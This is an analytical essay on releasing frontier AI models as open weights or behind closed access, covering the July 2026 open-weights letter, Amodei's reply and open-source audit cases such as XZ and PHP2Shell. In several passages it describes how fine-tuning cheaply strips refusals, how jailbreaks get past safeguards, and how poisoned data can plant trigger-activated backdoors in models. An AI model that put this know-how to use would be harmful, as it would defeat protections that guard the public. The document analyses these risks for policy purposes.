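# Open or closed release of frontier AI models: public audits, staged access and single points of failure

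## Ways of releasing a model, and what it takes to audit and patch one

A company that has trained a powerful AI model can keep it for its own staff, give access to a few approved outsiders, sell access over the internet, or publish the model's files for anyone to download. People in the field often call this choice "open versus closed". Advocates of open release argue that outsiders find and fix flaws the developer missed, and that a world with many independent models is less vulnerable to the failure of any one. Advocates of restriction answer that nobody can recall a published file, and that a slower release gives defenders time to prepare. The dispute is sharpest over frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, because a model that is good at finding security holes in software can help both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them.

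A developer mainly publishes or withholds a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without asking its developer. They can also change it, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model legal drafting or a minority language, but it can also train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

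### From internal use to full publication

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from models that nobody outside the developer can use to models released with everything that went into making them. More open release makes outside research easier but risks harder to control. One of the levels, staged release, is a timetable in which a developer widens access to a model in steps and studies the effects in between, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. If we leave out staged release and sort server access by who is allowed in, five options remain.

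| Release option | Who can inspect it | Who can alter it | Who can monitor use | Who can repair it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Developer and invited auditors | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Vetted users | Vetted users, usually through inputs and outputs | Developer | Developer | Developer, for all users at once | Developer, user by user if need be |
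| Public access through servers | Anyone, through inputs and outputs | Developer; customers too, if it sells fine-tuning | Developer | Developer, for all users at once | Developer |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone with the hardware | Nobody centrally; hosting firms may see their own customers | Anyone, but only in their own copy | Nobody |
| Weights, data and code | As above, plus how the model came about | As above, plus retraining for those who can pay | As above | As above | Nobody |

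Black-box access lets people only send inputs and read outputs, while white-box access lets them inspect and alter the weights. A developer can give a chosen auditor white-box access without publishing anything, so the "inspect" column shows what usually happens rather than a hard limit.

The dividing line is where the weights become downloadable and the developer no longer appears in the last three columns. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) ends its "closed" category at the same point. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Some of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes open weights, so the claim is hard to dismiss as a rival's argument against open release.

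Open release can also protect users, because nobody can take a downloaded model away from someone with the machines to run it (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026, *Can Open Be Too Open?*). A hospital that builds on a closed model has no such protection if the developer raises its prices, retires the model or falls out with a government.

The reasoning behind the closed half of the range goes back to *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). A model is both information, in a file that people can copy, and a tool, and a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. The developer must limit who may use the model and for what, and must also limit modification, since users could otherwise train away the limits on use. Shevlane doubted that publishing only part of a model could provide the same control. For example, Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive output from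 their chatbot DialoGPT published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online had full use of the model, while the rest could not use it at all.

Sending the model files only to vetted people is unreliable because the recipients can pass them on. Leaks can also defeat a plan to delay release. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to Solaiman.

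Being allowed to download a model also doesn't mean being able to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the processors needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, cost $200,000 or more, even at reduced numerical precision. Kimi K3 is about seven times that size. Renting processors costs less, but "anyone" in the table still means rather few people, which limits the number of both auditors and attackers. The effect on the two groups may not be equal. As Tse and colleagues note, one well-equipped team can strip a model's safeguards and repost the result for others to download. Auditors can share their findings too, but publishing a report does not change the copies people already have.

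### Open weights and open source

Companies and newspapers often call downloadable models "open source". In software, that phrase means that anyone may read, change and pass on a program's human-readable code. Most downloadable models don't meet that definition, and "open-weight" is the accurate term for them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, explain that developers usually keep back the training data and training code, and that some licences, such as the one for Meta's Llama models, restrict what users may do. Licence terms are also hard to enforce. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade.

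In October 2026 Zingg and colleagues sorted current models by what their developers publish. Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large 3 come as weights only. Models that also come with data and code include OLMo, from the American institute Ai2, and the Swiss Apertus 1.5.

James Landay, who directs Stanford HAI, says of releasing only a model's weights, "That's not an open model. That's open distribution." Without the training data, he argues, outsiders cannot study how a model acquired its cultural assumptions or properly check how fairly it represents different groups. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, add a more basic problem. A high test score means little if the test questions were in the training data, and only someone who can search that data can tell whether they were.

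Publishing everything helps less than the comparison with software suggests, though. Anyone can rebuild an open-source program from its code and check that the result matches the published version bit for bit. Zingg and colleagues explain that this fails for models because frontier training involves randomness, so the same recipe and data yield different weights, and because hardly anyone could pay for the attempt. Methods for proving that given weights came from given data have worked on models with about one billion weights, far fewer than frontier models have. A dishonest developer could also hide a backdoor, a behaviour set off by a trigger phrase, by slipping a few poisoned documents into an enormous dataset. The auditor of a fully open model therefore has much more to examine, but still has to trust the developer's claim that the published data produced the published weights.

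### Safeguards inside and around the weights

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use. Some safeguards are built into the weights, mainly by training the model to decline certain requests. Others operate outside the model. Developers run classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they rate as dangerous, and they also monitor accounts and ban abusers. They combine these measures because each one lets some harmful use through. A jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, requires no access to the weights, and Bengio and colleagues found that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

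Only the safeguards inside the weights survive publication. A developer can ship a classifier along with an open-weight model, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who runs the model can trivially disable it. Fine-tuning can also quickly remove the refusals trained into the weights. Researchers have tried to build models that resist this, and they often report that a defence withstood thousands of training examples. When other teams attacked the same defences, the best held for several hundred steps. Even if a defence held for thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to break it, though a model of Kimi K3's size would surely cost more. The most promising alternative is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less for an attacker to recover.

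Closed models are not safe by default. Customers have used fine-tuning services sold by developers to override safeguards on models they could not download. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want any comparison of open and closed models to start from how well the closed model's defences work in practice.

### Why a flaw in a model is not like a bug

If a program crashes when someone types a very long name, a programmer can find the line that fails to check the length, add the check and send out a new version. A model may refuse to explain how to make a poison when asked in English, but explain it when asked in a language that was rare in its training data. Zingg and colleagues cite several studies of this pattern. It probably occurs because the model has learned the language well enough to reply but not well enough to recognise the request as harmful. A programmer can't fix this by finding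 a faulty line, because the behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting together, and nobody can yet tell by inspecting them what the model will do.

The developer can fine-tune the model on refusals in more languages. This reduces the problem, but fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove a flaw and sometimes only hides it better. The developer can also put a classifier in front of the model, which blocks the route to the flaw without removing it. Retraining from scratch is the only way to be certain that a particular flaw is gone, but it is too expensive to do for every newly discovered flaw. Even a retrained model keeps producing new text, some of which may be unsafe for reasons nobody has discovered yet.

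The word "patch", borrowed from software, covers any of these changes, and how many users a patch reaches depends on how the model was released. When the developer of a closed model updates its own servers, every user gets the new version. An open-weight developer can only post new weights and rely on users to install them. Some users run the model offline and never hear of the update. Others have fine-tuned their copy, and switching to the new weights would undo that work or break what they built on it.

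The last difference concerns who gets hurt, and I think it is the most important one for this debate.

 

Open-source software is a poor analogy for patching an open model against misuse. A security hole in ordinary software mostly endangers the people who run it, so they have reason to install the patch, and each one who does leaves attackers with fewer targets. A jailbreak endangers other people, and someone who wants poison instructions will keep the old version however many other users update. The analogy is better for flaws that harm the user, such as a model that writes insecure code.

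White-box access also helps both defenders and attackers find flaws faster. Attacks developed with access to a model's weights tend to work better than those developed without it, and some also work on other models, including closed ones. Defenders can therefore study an open-weight model to get early warning of weaknesses that closed models share, but attackers can also use it to practise without being monitored.

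### Marginal risk

The danger of releasing a model depends partly on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a model that provides accurate information about a dangerous pathogen. Releasing it adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia. By contrast, image models that users can fine-tune to make sexual pictures of a particular person added substantial risk, because they made such abuse much easier than it had been with older tools.

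In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against this standard and found six incomplete. This showed that evidence was lacking but did not rule out danger. They also found that open models added little risk in automated bug-hunting, though that finding applies to the models of that time.

The answer also depends on the baseline. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found that developers variously compare new models with human performance, their own previous models and competitors' models. If the baseline moves with each release, small increases in risk can add up to a large one without appearing in any single comparison. Suppose each of ten successive models makes some attack 5 percent more likely than the previous model did. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet the attack ends up about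 63 percent more likely than at the start. Ziosi and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem. A fixed baseline would reveal the rise, but developers have not agreed on one.

### Three questions to ask of an incident

Specific incidents are easier to judge than openness in general, which people can debate for a long time without answering each other's arguments. Three questions cover most of the dispute.

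An audit here means an examination by people who do not work for the developer. When an audit finds a flaw, it matters whether the auditors needed the weights, the training data or only an ordinary account. If an ordinary account was enough, the discovery gives little support for publishing weights. It also matters whether anyone examined the model at all, since open weights allow scrutiny but do not provide the people, money or hardware for it.

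How a model is released affects who can repair it and how many users the repair reaches. A researcher who fixes a downloaded copy shows that a fix exists, but doesn't fix the copies other people run. The developer of a closed model can deliver a fix to every user, but outsiders must wait for the developer to act and often cannot check what it did. A staged release helps only if defenders use the interval to repair something before the wider public, including attackers, gets the same capability.

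A single point of failure is a part whose breakdown stops or endangers everything that depends on it, and a closed model with millions of users can be one. Having many models helps only if they do not share the same weakness. Engineers call it correlated failure when systems fail together from a common cause. Kapoor and colleagues expected open weights to reduce this danger, because users customise their copies and the copies become less alike. Tse and colleagues see the opposite risk when a large share of applications is built on a few open models, because the applications all inherit the same flaws. Both can be true of the same model, since customised copies can still share flaws in the parts users left unchanged.

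## The July 2026 open letter for open weights, and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026, a Chinese model set off a public quarrel among American technology companies over how to release powerful models. Moonshot launched the model, Kimi K3, on 16 July and promised to publish its weights soon. K3 scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than its rivals, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*.

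Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described renewed US government efforts to keep such models out. In 2025 officials had considered putting Chinese AI companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would in effect have cut off American access without a licence. They had also considered a security advisory, new supply-chain rules, and an order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared slowing innovation stopped all four plans, but some of them had since left.

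Officials also complained of theft. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model Fable through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) noted that the administration defended open weights in general that same week. An expert interviewed by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) said nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models as such. But most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a ban on Chinese models would have removed much of what American companies were using.

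### Huang's interview

Jensen Huang, the head of leading AI chipmaker Nvidia, defended the Chinese models on 21 July in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*. He argued that outside researchers can inspect an open model, expose its weaknesses and build defences. He said the world would be far more vulnerable if it relied on "one single model, one single point of attack, one single source of failure".

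He also argued that a downloaded Chinese model doesn't give Beijing a backdoor, because companies can customise it and run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the model can reach. A sandbox protects well against a model sending data to China, but less well against hidden behaviour trained into the weights. If a model writes subtly insecure code, that code leaves the sandbox as soon as a programmer uses it.

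Huang then discussed Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills that only vetted defenders could use. He wanted Anthropic to offer it to everyone "as a service" and to harden it through testing and rapid fixes. This would widen access without publishing the weights. Anthropic would still run Mythos on its own servers, and outsiders could test it only through an ordinary account.

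His other reason was that holding Mythos back achieves little when "open models are available anyhow". This argument about marginal risk depends on how good the open models are, and it was weak when he made it. On 23 July two government testing bodies, the British AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported that K3's cyber skills were significantly below those of other frontier models.

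The argument was stronger by September, when an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) could build complete exploits about as well as the Mythos version Anthropic had withheld five months earlier. This account comes from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models jointly with the House's China committee.

### The argument of the letter

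On 24 July, Huang shared an open letter to policymakers in his first post on X (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. In outline, they argued as follows.

1. Startups, universities and public bodies can build on open-weight models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task.
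2. This makes developers, cloud companies and chipmakers compete, which lowers costs and spreads the gains.
3. Customers who hold the weights control their own data and do not depend on a single provider.
4. Open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Developers lose control of them on release, and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.
5. Where attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability.
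6. Open models allow many teams to find weaknesses, develop safeguards and make repairs, as happened with open-source software.
7. Closed models are not safe by default, because people can breach or misuse them and outsiders may not notice when they fail. If a few closed models hold most of the advanced capability, they become single points of failure.
8. Therefore the government should not prohibit open weights or restrict them prematurely. It should widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

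The signatories also defended distillation as a common technique and asked for targeted legal remedies where someone extracts a model's abilities unlawfully.

The points about cost, competition and control would hold even for a harmless model, so they can't show that releasing a dangerous one is wise. That depends on the security argument, which has gaps. Defenders may well need models as capable as the attackers', but a closed model can meet that need if its developer lets them use it. The signatories' argument therefore also depends on closed developers sometimes refusing. Nvidia gave an example on 27 July in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, the founding statement of a group that builds open security tools. After a break-in that month, Hugging Face had turned to an open-weight model because closed ones blocked its investigation.

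The letter also discusses two kinds of repair without distinguishing them. A capable model can help people find vulnerabilities in ordinary software, which its maintainers can then fix. Repairing the model itself is harder, because fixing one copy doesn't fix the copies other people have.

The demand to wait for demonstrated harms is hard to reconcile with the admission that developers lose control of released weights, because once a published model has caused serious harm, a regulator can only restrict the next one. The signatories do call for rigorous evaluation and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Both can reveal a danger before release, but the signatories don't say whether a bad result should stop a developer from publishing.

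### What Amodei accepted and what he rejected

Anthropic did not sign the letter. On 27 July it published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Moonshot made K3's weights available for download the same day, as *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) reported.

Amodei accepted much of the letter. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use them would do nothing to prevent misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

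His main worry was that an authoritarian government might build models more powerful than America's and use them for military superiority or repression, which it could do whether or not anyone published the weights. He therefore wanted to stop sales of powerful chips to China and crack down on large-scale distillation. His secondary concern was misuse and badly aligned models. He thought open weights were potentially riskier than closed ones in this respect, because safeguards and monitoring are hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them once they are published.

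He rejected the claims that open weights "necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards" and that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers". He thought the opposite was at least as likely. He gave the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He pointed to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines.

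The word "necessarily" makes the claims easier to reject than what the signatories wrote, which was that openness "may be one of the most important paths" to safety. Still, the biology example is a fair reply to anyone who treats wide access as good for defence in general, since one field where attackers have the advantage is enough to refute that. The example has little bearing on cybersecurity, the field the signatories had in mind, where a company can sometimes ship a fix within hours, so both sides could be right about their own fields.

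Amodei proposed mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He wrote that the testing would have to be global to be effective, and he thought China might cooperate at least on preventing biological weapons, since that is in its interest too.

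Testing both open and closed models requires different tests for each. A closed model reaches users with its classifiers and monitoring in place, so testers should try to get past them. Testers should assume that someone will remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and measure what the model can do without them.

Tests also answer only part of the question about attackers and defenders, because they can show that a model writes working exploits but not how quickly hospitals will install the patches or how many criminals will use the model. If developers are barred from publishing the weights of a model that fails, mandatory testing amounts to a ban on open release above some level of capability, and the two sides are further apart than Amodei's agreeable tone suggests.

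### What evidence could settle

Both sides agree that nobody can recall published weights. Whether the government should accept a given level of risk in return for cheaper AI and more competition is partly a value judgement. Most of the other premises are empirical.

| Claim | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| Open weights lower costs and widen access | Prices, and how many organisations adopt open models and why |
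| Open weights prevent dependence on one supplier | How easily customers switch, and whether developers keep publishing new versions on the same terms |
| Outsiders find and repair flaws in open models | Flaws that auditors could find only with the weights, and the share of running copies that receive the repair |
| Wide access helps defenders more than attackers | Attacks and repairs after comparable releases, counted separately for each field |
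| Open weights make safeguards easier to develop | Safeguards that outsiders built using the weights, and how long these withstand people trying to remove them |
| Many models are safer than a few | Records of outages, and tests of whether different models fail in the same way |

The House investigation supports the claim about cost. American companies told the committees they were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were inexpensive, customisable and competitive with leading American systems. The committees found more reason to doubt the claim about dependence. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Companies can keep the models they already have but may not get later versions.

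On attack and defence, the committees pointed to South Korea, where hackers breached several of the largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The committees also estimated that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's model would cost a few thousand dollars.

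This shows that attackers use open models, which the signatories had never denied. To show that attackers gain more than defenders, someone would also have to count the attacks that open models helped to prevent and find out whether the Korean attacker could have done the same with a closed model. The Hugging Face break-in is equally limited as evidence for the other side, because it is one case in which an open model helped a defender.

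The think tank Brookings took the signatories' side in *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026). Its strongest point is that safeguards on closed models can prevent honest users from finding and patching security holes. It also claims that only a closed developer's own staff examine the model's inner workings. This is often true in practice, but developers can also give chosen auditors white-box access.

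### Who gains from each position

Nvidia sells the hardware that open models run on, so Huang has a commercial reason to want as many open models as possible. He told Axios that "free AI should be great for chips." An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* said Nvidia could offer its own cheap open models to sell more chips, which would put pressure on Anthropic's prices. Amodei's proposal to keep chips out of China would also cost Nvidia sales.

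Anthropic makes its money by selling access to closed models, and free models of similar quality threaten that income. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by August the company's revenue was running at $65 billion a year and it was preparing to go public. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused Amodei of seeking rules that only a company like Anthropic could easily follow. Amodei answered that Anthropic favours rules that exempt smaller companies and less capable models.

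Accounts also differ on what the closed developers did in private. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. This is compatible with Amodei's statement, since limits on chips and distillation also restrict Chinese rivals. A source close to the administration had told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies proposed a ban on open-source models every three to five months. If Anthropic was one of those companies, Amodei's denial is false, but the source named nobody.

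Commercial interest does not explain every signature. Google and OpenAI, which offer mostly closed models, joined within days, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reported. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories on 2 August, and a day later Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gave the number as more than 270, including Amazon. OpenAI could sign without giving up its complaints about Chinese rivals, because the letter does not specifically defend Chinese models. Companies that sell closed models also had a reason to fear government limits, since the administration had used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. The signatures show how widely the industry opposed restrictions, but they add no evidence about security.

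The White House retreated. Its August framework lets companies voluntarily submit closed models for government review and says that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). By November, American policy had moved towards Amodei's other two measures, with tighter chip rules and a crackdown on distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad.

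### Where the European exemption ends

The European Union's AI Act already treats open models differently up to a certain level of risk. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested them, give information to companies that build on them, and appoint a representative if they are based outside the EU. The European Commission (2025) explained in its guidelines that developers of open models are exempt from these duties because published weights already provide transparency. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because the weights reveal little about either.

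To qualify, a developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use, and must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model for free. Licences that allow only research use do not qualify, and neither do those that require a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The new Chinese licences that the House committees described would probably fail for this reason.

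The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each word fragment in the training data. A model that uses 100 billion weights at a time and trains on 20 trillion fragments would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model isn't dangerous. The rules for systemic-risk models are close to what Amodei asked for. Whether or not the weights are public, developers must test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

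The rules are less suited to people who alter an open model. Someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, but removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to models, order developers to reduce risks, and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 employees when these powers began, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, as it states in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The developer of a closed model can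 comply by switching off access in Europe, but the developer of an open-weight model can take down only its own download page.

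## Heartbleed, XZ and PHP2Shell: public auditing in open-source software

The signatories of the July letter supported their security argument with the example of open-source software, where many teams find and repair weaknesses. The programmer Eric Raymond set out this idea in his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, which described how volunteers around the world had built the Linux operating system. He named it Linus's law, after Linux's founder, Linus Torvalds: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Raymond's longer version is that, with enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly pin down almost any problem, and someone, perhaps a different person, will find the fix obvious.

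The rule works only if people can read the code and enough of them do. It also requires a maintainer, a person or team in charge of the official version, who has time to judge the changes that others propose. The repaired version then has to reach the people running the old one. The words "given enough" make the rule hard to refute, because its defenders can say of any bug that survived for years that too few people were looking. It is more useful to ask which of these conditions failed.

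### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is free code that a large share of websites use to encrypt their connections. In March 2012 its developers released a version with a new feature that lacked a check on the length of a message. The omission, later named Heartbleed, let anyone on the internet read fragments of a server's memory, which could include passwords and the server's secret keys. The flaw remained for just over two years, even though the code was public and some of the world's richest companies depended on it.

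Neel Mehta of Google and engineers at the Finnish firm Codenomicon independently found Heartbleed in the spring of 2014. Mehta was reading the code line by line. The Codenomicon engineers were working on a tool that tests running programs from outside, a method that would also have worked on closed software.

Few people had reviewed OpenSSL's code because hardly anyone paid for reviews. The project had one full-time programmer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. After Heartbleed, large technology companies set up a fund for similarly neglected projects.

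The second half of Raymond's rule held up better, since the fix took only a few lines. OpenSSL published it on 7 April 2014 and Linux distributors quickly passed it on, but server operators still had to install it and replace any keys that might have leaked. Security researcher Robert Graham scanned the internet and found about 600,000 vulnerable servers when the news broke, 318,000 a month later and 309,000 a month after that. Attentive owners had updated within weeks, and most of the others apparently never heard about the bug or didn't care.

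### The XZ backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of file-compression tools included in nearly every Linux system. For years a single unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. From late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent in useful improvements, while other accounts, probably run by the same people, complained that Collin was too slow and should share the job. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and, on 24 February 2024, released a version containing a backdoor. It would have let the holder of a secret key take over many Linux machines that accept remote logins.

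Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer with no role in XZ, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ and announced the backdoor on 29 March, five weeks after its release. Distributors went back to an older version almost at once. Only test and fast-moving editions of Linux had picked up the backdoored version. The editions that most servers run adopt new versions late, which delays repairs but protected users in this case.

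Both sides of the openness debate can cite the XZ case. Freund could trace a small oddity in other people's software to its cause, whereas the user of a closed product could only have reported it to the manufacturer. But the attacker got in because the project accepted help from strangers and its maintainer was worn out.

Reading the public code would also have helped little. The attacker had disguised the main part of the backdoor as damaged test files, and had put the script that activated it in the packaged download but not in the project's public repository.

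### PHP2Shell

The programming language PHP runs on the servers of roughly 70 percent of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let someone without an account run commands on a server. The flaws lie in how PHP manages memory and recovers from errors, and they affect every version since 2012, according to Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*. Tolmo sells AI security testing, so the title also advertises its product, but the writer, Mihail Kirov, knew the code first-hand from auditing it two years earlier.

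Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency commissioned that audit from the security firm Quarkslab. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) explains that the budget limited it to the most critical parts of PHP. Kirov and four colleagues spent 57 days on it and found two related flaws in the code behind PHP2Shell. They concluded that the flaws could crash servers but missed the more dangerous effect, partly because the server setup they were testing hid it. The published report left both findings blank until fixes were ready, and hosting companies had nothing to act on for two years.

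While fixing one of Quarkslab's findings, a PHP developer noticed the first signs of the deeper problem. The security team drafted several fixes, but each would have broken existing software, slowed the language down or created new ways to crash it. The team decided by consensus and could not agree on a fix, and because nobody had a working attack, it prioritized other work. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure". People had found the problem, but the fix was not obvious to anyone, contrary to the second half of Linus's law.

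The security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July 2026 under an OpenAI programme and reported a working attack 12 days later. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day, and both OpenAI and the security firm Wiz later found other ways to reach it. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Because a closed model helped to audit open code, the case is stronger evidence for publishing code than for publishing weights.

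AI also gave the maintainers more reports to review. Between July and October they worked through more than 100 that turned out to be invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, and a person decided on each one. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the reviewers as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time.

The repair took about ten weeks of secret work and, by Pearlman's account, changed about 200 files. PHP's developers gave it to software distributors in advance so that everyone could publish together on 22 October. Two days before, the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online. Calif then published a video of its attack by mistake, and the company Chainguard released software containing the fix early (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). An early fix is dangerous because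 attackers can compare it with the old version to find the flaw. PHP's developers released the fix a day early.

Even open-source maintainers keep a serious flaw secret until the repair is ready, and tell a few trusted companies first. This is a small staged release of information about a flaw rather than of a model. In this case, the information leaked after about ten weeks.

Website owners had to install the fix themselves, and some took their sites offline until they could. PHP's developers no longer issue fixes for version 8.1 and older, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*. Greig cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of the vulnerable systems may never be patched. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first fix was incomplete and that PHP's developers had to correct it in November, along with other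 critical flaws.

### The attacks that followed

Attackers achieved less than many people had feared. A day after the release, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). A likely reason is that after five days no publicly available attack worked reliably on an ordinary PHP installation, according to CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026).

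The date of the first attempt is uncertain. CrowdSec, which filters traffic to websites, blocked an attempt on the morning of 21 October, a few hours before the fix came out. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. If that is right, someone knew of the flaws before the public leak.

Skilled attackers did better. The security company Dream found that a suspected Chinese group had broken into 24 firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October, by combining an attack tailored to that product with a second flaw, in Linux. On 22 of them, the group only left itself a way back in. It went further on the other two, which seemed to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) says that the group had installed Anthropic's Claude Code and used the Chinese models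 DeepSeek and Kimi. Because the group also had a closed developer's tool, the case doesn't show that the attack succeeded because of open weights.

By 30 October, nobody had found a WordPress site, the most common kind of PHP website, that attackers had compromised through PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*). Palo Alto Networks first blamed PHP2Shell for a widely reported break-in at a European government agency, then withdrew the claim (The Hacker News, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity*).

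The firewalls show how long a repair can take to reach users. PHP was only one component inside them, so their owners needed an update from the manufacturer, Palo Alto Networks, as well as a fix from PHP's developers. *Palo Alto Networks Patches Fragnesia Flaw Used to Root Firewalls* (Arghire, 2026) did not report a patch for the Linux flaw that the attackers had used alongside PHP2Shell until late November.

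These three famous failures are a biased sample. Volunteers fix many ordinary bugs in open-source software every year without making the news, and closed software also contains flaws that remain for a decade. We can't use these cases to judge which kind of software is safer overall, but they help show what public auditing depends on and whether a published model provides it.

### What carries over to model weights

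The first assumption, that the code is readable, fails almost completely for model weights, because they are only numbers. The closest parallel in the three cases is the disguised test data in XZ, which was public for weeks without the people who saw it understanding what it was. An auditor of a model has to rely more on noticing odd behaviour, as Freund did at the start.

Freund was also lucky that the XZ backdoor slowed the software down. A model does about the same amount of arithmetic for each word fragment whatever it writes, so a hidden behaviour trained into its weights would probably not slow it down. Auditors would have to try the right trigger phrase by chance, or find traces of the behaviour in the model's internal activity.

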